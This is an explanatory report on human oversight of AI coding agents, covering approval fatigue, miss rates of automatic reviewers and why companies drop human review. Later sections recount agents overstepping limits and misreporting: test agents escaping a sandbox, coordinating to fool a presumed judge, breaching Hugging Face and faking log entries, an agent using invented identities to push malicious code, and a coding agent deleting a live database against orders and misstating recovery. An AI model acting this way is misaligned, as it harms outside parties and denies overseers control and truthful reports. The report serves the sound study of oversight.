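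Real users refuse about 30 requests in 1,000, more than the perfect reviewer in this example, but both dangerous requests could still be among the 970 they allow. Judging their attention requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so a planted command is much more useful than an approval rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A company that takes this as trust might give the agent permanent permission for things its users never meant to allow.

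Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do read plans, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, more respondents intervened when an agent misunderstood the task (65%) or chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) than when it was about to run a risky command (34%).

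Plans are suited to human approval because users know what they want better than they know what a line of code will do. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves only the plan can't catch an error in a command.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the model found harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

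The comparison was not randomised, so people who keep manual approval may do different work from those who choose auto mode. Some may keep it because their work is riskier.

The flagging could also create a difference where none exists. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of them with serious harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, but they flag 160 sessions in total with manual approval and 420 in auto mode, perhaps because they also flag harmful attempts that the AI reviewer blocked. Harm then appears in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic did not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, so readers can't rule out this explanation. Anthropic could settle the question by assigning users to a mode at random and counting harm across all their sessions.

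### What the AI reviewer misses

An earlier test used real actions that Claude had attempted. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised. The AI reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. This cut wrong blocks to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised misses to 17% of overreaching ones. Anthropic accepted more danger in exchange for fewer interruptions, although the agent usually only has to try again after a wrong block.

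In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

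This weakness matters most when instructions are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that overstepped. This was partly because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the AI reviewer, and agents can often do the same damage by editing a file as by running a command. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did examine, and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

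| Actions tested | Share missed in auto mode |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 17% |
| Overreaching actions on ambiguous requests | 81% |

Anthropic changed the reviewer between some of these tests, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict the 17%. But the 89% success rate in August clearly applied to easy cases, where the command itself looked dangerous. Nobody has reported how well people do on the ambiguous requests, so those results don't show that human approval would be better.

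### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem goes deeper than tired users. They argue that agents, as companies now design them, damage the abilities that oversight needs:

1. An overseer has to stay alert, keep track of what the agent is doing and know the work well enough to recognise a mistake.
2. Agents produce more material than people can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, so people fall back on quick judgments.
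3. People who leave the work to agents get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn it.
4. If developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents, they may reward whatever a tired person accepts, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Later agents would then be harder to oversee.

The second step has support outside the laboratory. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But reviewers may have had good reason to approve more of the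 agents' code if its quality had improved. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of quality.

The evidence for skill loss is thinner. Mitchell and her co-authors cite people's own accounts of losing skills, along with early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that engineers who use agents become worse at catching errors. The final step, in which training rewards poor oversight, is plausible, but they describe it only as a possibility and have not observed it.

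People learned when to trust search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that this does not mean they will adapt to supervising agents. A search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan while the agent is carrying it out. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that expecting better-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated.

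They propose remedies for both developers and employers:

- Reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together, instead of asking about each one.
- Employers plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training.
- Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.

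Their article is a position paper and tests none of these. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Such a display could weaken oversight if the extra confidence leads people to check less.

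Reducing the number of prompts is not enough either. Yan let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for participants who reviewed each action individually. In 114 of their 140 rules, they told the assistant to ask each time, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about.

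Some indirect evidence supports showing all the changes together. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve actions without checking them for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. However, the comparisons may not be the reason, since careful people may do both.

### When human review works

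People find more when they review one finished piece of work and have time to test it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The programmers knew that these checks covered only the basics, and they could run their own tests before moving on. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

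They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the figures don't prove that slower reading finds more defects, but they give an idea of how long careful review takes. At 10.8 minutes each, an engineer with an hour a day for review could check five changes, whereas a typical Claude Code session includes about forty actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules.

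More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If skill loss is real, it would weaken the ability reviewers most need, and practice at supervising agents might not replace it.

Reviewers often can't tell when their own checking has failed. The programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. Telling people about their misses may help. The programmers saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half, although practice could explain part of the increase.

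Human approval helps only if the reviewer can stop the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that asking for approval after an irreversible action merely notifies the reviewer. Even a timely refusal may not stop the agent, because agents tend to look for another way to proceed. The reviewer also needs to be free to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who gain nothing from an approval and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

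The engineer's decision whether to merge the agent's repair of the export button can meet these conditions, because she makes it once, can spend ten minutes on it, knows the code and can send the change back before it reaches a customer. The forty or so permission prompts she answers rarely meet them. Anthropic no longer wants users to approve every command, but it still advises them to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

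## Why companies remove the human step

Coding agents finish changes much faster than engineers can review them at ten minutes each.

### The reviewer as a bottleneck

If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each change, she can review 24 in an eight-hour day. Ten agents that each finish a change every 10 minutes produce 480 in the same day, so she can review 5% of their work. To review every change, the company would need 20 reviewers (10 agents × 20 minutes per review / 10 minutes per change). If the next model works twice as fast and people read no faster, the company would need 40.

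The company could hire 19 more reviewers, but their wages would reduce the savings that made agents attractive. It could review a random 5% of the changes, but each bad change would then have a 95% chance of going unreviewed. It could leave the reviewing to software. Or it could slow the ten agents down to match its one reviewer, but each could then finish only one change every 200 minutes. Together they would produce in a day what one agent at full speed produces in half a day. If the company does none of these, its reviewer may still approve all 480 changes, spending one minute on each.

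### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company as it ran into this problem. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

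The company reached its target in the tenth month. The changes had not become smaller, so engineers were not simply splitting their work into more pieces. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 1.5 times, though the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

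| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 by April 2026. Based on these percentages, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

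Careful review also remained slow. Before volumes rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests that a human reviewed with comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its work through careful review.

The code did not get noticeably worse. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and developers were not unusually likely to submit a bug fix just after their AI-written code was merged. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have made up for the missing people, or the people may not have been catching much before. Either way, a manager who looked at the company's chosen metric would have seen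 that output doubled, but would have learned nothing about review.

This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and managers keen to use them. Its experience is good evidence of how human review can weaken under pressure, but other companies may respond differently.

### What oversight costs

Reviewers also cost money. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that for a customer-service agent in banking, human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the running costs that rise with the amount of work. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, account for 20% to 25%. Halving the cost of oversight would therefore cut these costs by more than a third, compared with little more than a tenth from halving the price of tokens.

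The estimate comes from McKinsey's own experience and covers one kind of agent. The firm notes that token costs are significant for tasks such as writing code. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. A manager there might have more reason to worry about delays than about reviewers' wages.

McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that 93% of respondents to one survey had exceeded their AI budgets, and that a fifth of respondents to another said their organisations had limited their use of AI because of its running costs. These surveys are weak evidence because McKinsey advises companies on AI. They also don't show whether companies that go over budget run fewer agents or pay fewer people to oversee them.

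Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The comparison was not controlled, so the developers who adopted it may already have been more productive. A study of AI tools in general by He and colleagues found that early adopters were producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted any of the tools. If auto mode caused the entire 25% increase, it would also lengthen the queue for review. The ten agents would produce 600 changes a day, and the company would need 25 reviewers.

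### Users who switch off the prompts

Many users had already removed the human step themselves before any company did. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. About half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, so in practice it can do almost anything without asking.

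Anthropic says that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. For any engineer who had already done so, auto mode adds an AI reviewer where there was no reviewer at all.

People grow more willing to skip approval as they use an agent more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop.

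Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions (being "in the loop") to watching the agent and stepping in (being "on the loop"). It therefore argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks the important thing is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

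The rise in interruptions suggests that some experienced users are paying attention, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic does not list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons. The study also can't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that nobody interrupted.

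People also supervised complex work less. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, people were involved in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic cautions that code is unusually easy to test. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take about as much expertise as doing it, so a user who only watches might notice much less.

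### Automatic approval becomes the default

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automatic approval as an optional research preview, a middle option between constant prompts and the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting, which skips them. Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can't affect anything important.

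On 14 August 2026, Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team subscriptions. Users who had chosen another default could keep it, and company administrators could turn auto mode off. Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for the tokens the AI reviewer uses. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

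On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to consider the change. They would get an email before the default changed for them.

The evidence for extending auto mode to other apps is weaker than the evidence for using it in Claude Code. Anthropic used what it learned from testing Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but all the data it published with the decision are for Claude Code. Some mistakes in other apps, such as an agent emailing the wrong client, cannot be undone the way a bad code edit often can.

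Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the coding tool Cursor both have an "Auto-review" mode. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats are ever interrupted. A low rate of interruption could mean that the agent behaves well or that the classifier misses actions it should block.

Some companies that use auto mode still have a person review the agents' work at the end. Adobe has agents build and check its pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished pull requests. Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their changes in the morning. This kind of review works best, but it declined at the company that He and colleagues studied.

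### The case against human approval

The best argument for these changes is that human approval never gave much protection. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues this in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares a person approving an agent's actions to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day. After weeks of false alarms, she becomes less careful and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a shortcut that has done no harm so far becomes normal practice.

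People who approve an agent's actions start out doing a good job, he says, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". This fits the test in which Claude Code's AI reviewer blocked many more dangerous commands than human testers did. A company that requires human approval may therefore slow its agents down and gain little safety, while its managers believe that somebody is checking.

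Brandwine would focus on controls that don't depend on people paying attention. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which agent acted and on whose behalf. The person who deployed an agent remains responsible if it causes an outage. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and a further policy limits these to what the task needs.

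He doesn't think these controls are foolproof. An agent asked to upgrade a database may keep trying to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do it. Amazon has had much better results from telling the agent why the action is forbidden, but this works only if the agent complies, so it can't replace the permissions.

Other large companies take similar positions. A Google Cloud executive describes a move to AI-led cyber defence overseen by humans. IBM wants people accountable at every stage of development and warns that a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", presumably because the approver takes the blame for a decision they could not really assess. All three companies sell AI services, so they benefit if customers conclude that agents need less approval. Their argument may still be right, but this interest is a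 reason to want independent evidence.

### Strengthening the check instead

If the nurse in the hospital example stops responding because most alarms are false, the hospital can fix the alarms instead of removing the nurse. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, makes a similar proposal for banks. He agrees that having a human in the loop is not enough, but wants banks to ask which risk each checkpoint is supposed to reduce and whether it does.

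Under this approach, a person might still decide on a rejected loan, a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient, while an agent with narrow permissions could assemble documents alone. The bank would consider the money at stake, the effect on the customer, the uncertainty of the case and whether anyone can reverse the action. It would also record where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only causes delay. Pan notes that Singapore's financial regulator already urges institutions to match their controls to the risk. His company sells software to businesses that use AI, and he offers no data on how well such checkpoints perform.

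Sending only the dangerous changes to a person could make the bottleneck manageable. If only 24 of the 480 daily changes need human review, one reviewer can give each the full 20 minutes. But something has to pick out those 24. If a program does it and misses one dangerous change in ten, two or three a day will go through without human review. The program will also flag some harmless changes, which take up time the reviewer doesn't have. The company would need to test the sorting with planted changes, just as it would test the review.

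Brandwine's controls and Pan's checkpoints can work together, since permissions limit what an agent can do by mistake and a reviewer can judge a permitted action that looks wrong. Even when a company knows who deployed an agent, it still needs a way to stop irreversible actions, because the money is gone by the time anyone checks the logs. But a company that finds a weak checkpoint can remove it in an afternoon and save money immediately, while improving it takes work and the benefit is hard to see.

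### Competition and what holds it back

A company that reviews every change carefully may ship later than a rival that doesn't. Customers notice the delay immediately, but the harm that review prevents is rare and may take months to appear. Brandwine describes Amazon as weighing the risk of using untested software against "the risk of falling behind". Managers pass this pressure on to staff. Brandwine and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

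Some plans for agentic workflows leave little time for supervision from the start. Banking Dive reports a McKinsey forecast in which bank employees each supervise 20 to 30 agents, which would leave 16 to 24 minutes per agent in an eight-hour day. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* describes one manager and a small team directing hundreds of agents. These are a consultancy's predictions, not evidence of what works, but they give managers an idea of what competitors may attempt.

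Whether a company gains by removing human review depends on how much of the resulting harm it bears. Suppose the 19 extra reviewers would cost $10,000 a day and prevent one serious incident every 100 days. The company would spend $1 million to prevent each incident, so hiring them would save it money only if an incident would cost it more than that. If half of the loss falls on customers who can't recover it, an incident would have to do more than $2 million of damage for the hiring to save the company money.

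Liability gives companies a reason to keep the human step, because it makes them pay for harm to others. The risk of losing trust can have a similar effect. McKinsey warns that without clear accountability, employees may distrust agentic workflows, regulators may not approve them and customers may stay away, though it doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Anthropic's slower timetable for Enterprise customers suggests that large buyers can at least delay a change they have not examined.

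Costly failures may also persuade a company to restore human review. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document obtained by the Financial Times first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss them. A senior vice president told staff that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

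Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, none involved code written by AI, and reports of new approval requirements are false. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the episode as proof that companies need senior staff to review critical changes, but its account of Amazon's response includes the approval requirements that Amazon denies introducing.

The one incident Amazon connects to AI is hard for either side to use as an example. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so a person had the chance to catch the mistake and missed it. Amazon also blames its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have. A second reviewer might have prevented that, but so might tighter limits on what one team's change could affect.

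## What unsupervised agents have done

In the Amazon incident, the AI tool gave bad advice to a person rather than acting on the website itself. Other agents have acted directly on real systems, and people found out afterwards. The best-documented case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began as a routine test at OpenAI.

### A test with the safeguards off

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent tries to break into a piece of software through a known flaw. To prove it succeeded, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure its models' full ability, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. The agents could install software only through a package server inside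 OpenAI.

Nobody approved the agents' actions during the test or watched them as they happened. According to OpenAI's technical report, security tools raised alerts about unusual activity, and staff were on call to respond. OpenAI also had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had used them mainly on its internal coding agents, so the security alerts were the only supervision of the agents in the test.

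The weak point was the package server, which many agents shared. They could leave notes on it for one another, and they found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note on the server, asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team saw the notes and some of the internet access |
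| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym, saw the message board and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, on which they had made themselves administrators | Staff took the server offline and rebuilt it with tighter access |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
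| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the breach |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The clearest example is the alert of 27 June. The responders had found the agents' message board and could have recommended ending the test, but they didn't recognise how serious the situation was. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the board or see why it mattered. The rebuilt server closed the route the agents had used, but agents found another within about a day of restarting.

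### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the following days from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

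The agents took less than four hours to work out how to calculate the flag for any task in the test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. They could have submitted the flags and passed, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an AI judge would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the next days trying to fool this judge, though METR's understanding is that OpenAI did not run one.

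Some of them thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs that would reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and shared them on the board. The next morning agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal passwords, and that afternoon they began running commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

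OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR had an AI system examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer and 30% in solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check the AI system's labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. But METR's explanation fits the order of events, because the agents had already worked out the flags. On either account, they were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

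Impossible tasks pushed the agents towards cheating. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one training exercise, which OpenAI discovered afterwards, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Nobody had noticed the cheating, so the training process scored it as a success and reinforced it.

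### One refusal among 1,200 agents

A human conspiracy with 700 members would risk refusals and leaks. METR found one agent that recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and declined to take part. It did not warn anyone, and the others did not need its help. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

Many of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were carrying out the attack, so "We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some decided that reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it. These transcripts give little reason to expect that agents would report misconduct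 even if a company gave them a way to do it.

The agents sometimes restrained one another. One wanted to email a researcher for access to a private dataset and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details. Checks between agents worked for some side issues, but they did not stop the break-in. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is not surprising that most of them made the same choice.

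The agents also interfered with the records that people would later rely on. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes it found were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer rather than human readers. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

METR also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The main events are well supported because OpenAI and Hugging Face traced them separately, but the counts of motives and hesitations are rougher.

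### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI, which was running the agents, had not yet noticed the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. This was nine days after the break-in began and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped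 all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also tested Codex's automatic reviewer on some of the transcripts and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Both claims are plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made them after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it calls the reviewer tests preliminary. An earlier alert would also have helped only if it had led to a different decision from the one made on 27 June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

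### The maintainer who said no

Two weeks after the breach, agents in a British government test began targeting real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and run it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. It also had not told the agents to keep away from real people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

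In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of chance matches in names and keywords.

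The maintainer, like an engineer deciding whether to merge an agent's repair, had one finished change to judge and kept it out by refusing to approve it. The fake identities were meant to make the change look as if other people supported it, and they might have swayed a reviewer who relied on apparent consensus. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The caution of these two people doesn't show that most reviewers would have caught the code.

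AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, so they went undetected for up to three days, but staff stopped all the runs within an hour of discovering them.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs influenced one another, so these figures do not establish that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a fifth of such tests. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort.

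In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. An agent that believes everyone it meets is part of an exercise may be less deceptive than it looks, although its messages would do the same damage.

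Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

### Deletions at work

Agents doing ordinary jobs have caused damage without anyone asking them to hack. In an early case from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes. It deleted his live database anyway, with records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and was able to restore it.

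Lemkin was supervising closely in one sense, since he had been giving the agent instructions for days. But the agent did not need his approval to delete the data, and it could disregard his written order to change nothing. He learned of the deletion only after the data were gone. A rollback repaired the damage, which he discovered only because he doubted what the agent told him. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

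Users have reported many similar failures, including those collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Most of these reports are users' accounts of their own losses, without the logs or outside investigators that the Hugging Face case had.

### Supervision, access and isolation

The agents in these cases had access they should not have had, so the absence of a human was not the only problem.

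| Case | Access | Isolation | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No direct internet, but a shared login to the package server | Failed | Staff received an alert and let the test continue |
| AISI | Open internet, on purpose | Held | No live monitoring of the test |
| Replit | Could delete live data | No barrier between development and live data | Instructions, but no approval for the deletion |

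Proper isolation would have prevented the Hugging Face breach even with nobody watching. Ending the test on 27 June would probably have prevented it too, so the harm required both a technical failure and a human one. There were too many agents for people to realistically review their actions. OpenAI lacked a program to screen the agents' actions and a rule requiring staff to stop the test when they were unsure.

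AISI's sandbox worked as designed, and no agent tried to break out of it. The harm was possible because AISI had granted more access than the task needed. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough. Live monitoring might have cut the delay from three days to minutes, but the agent could still have sent its first messages before anyone reacted.

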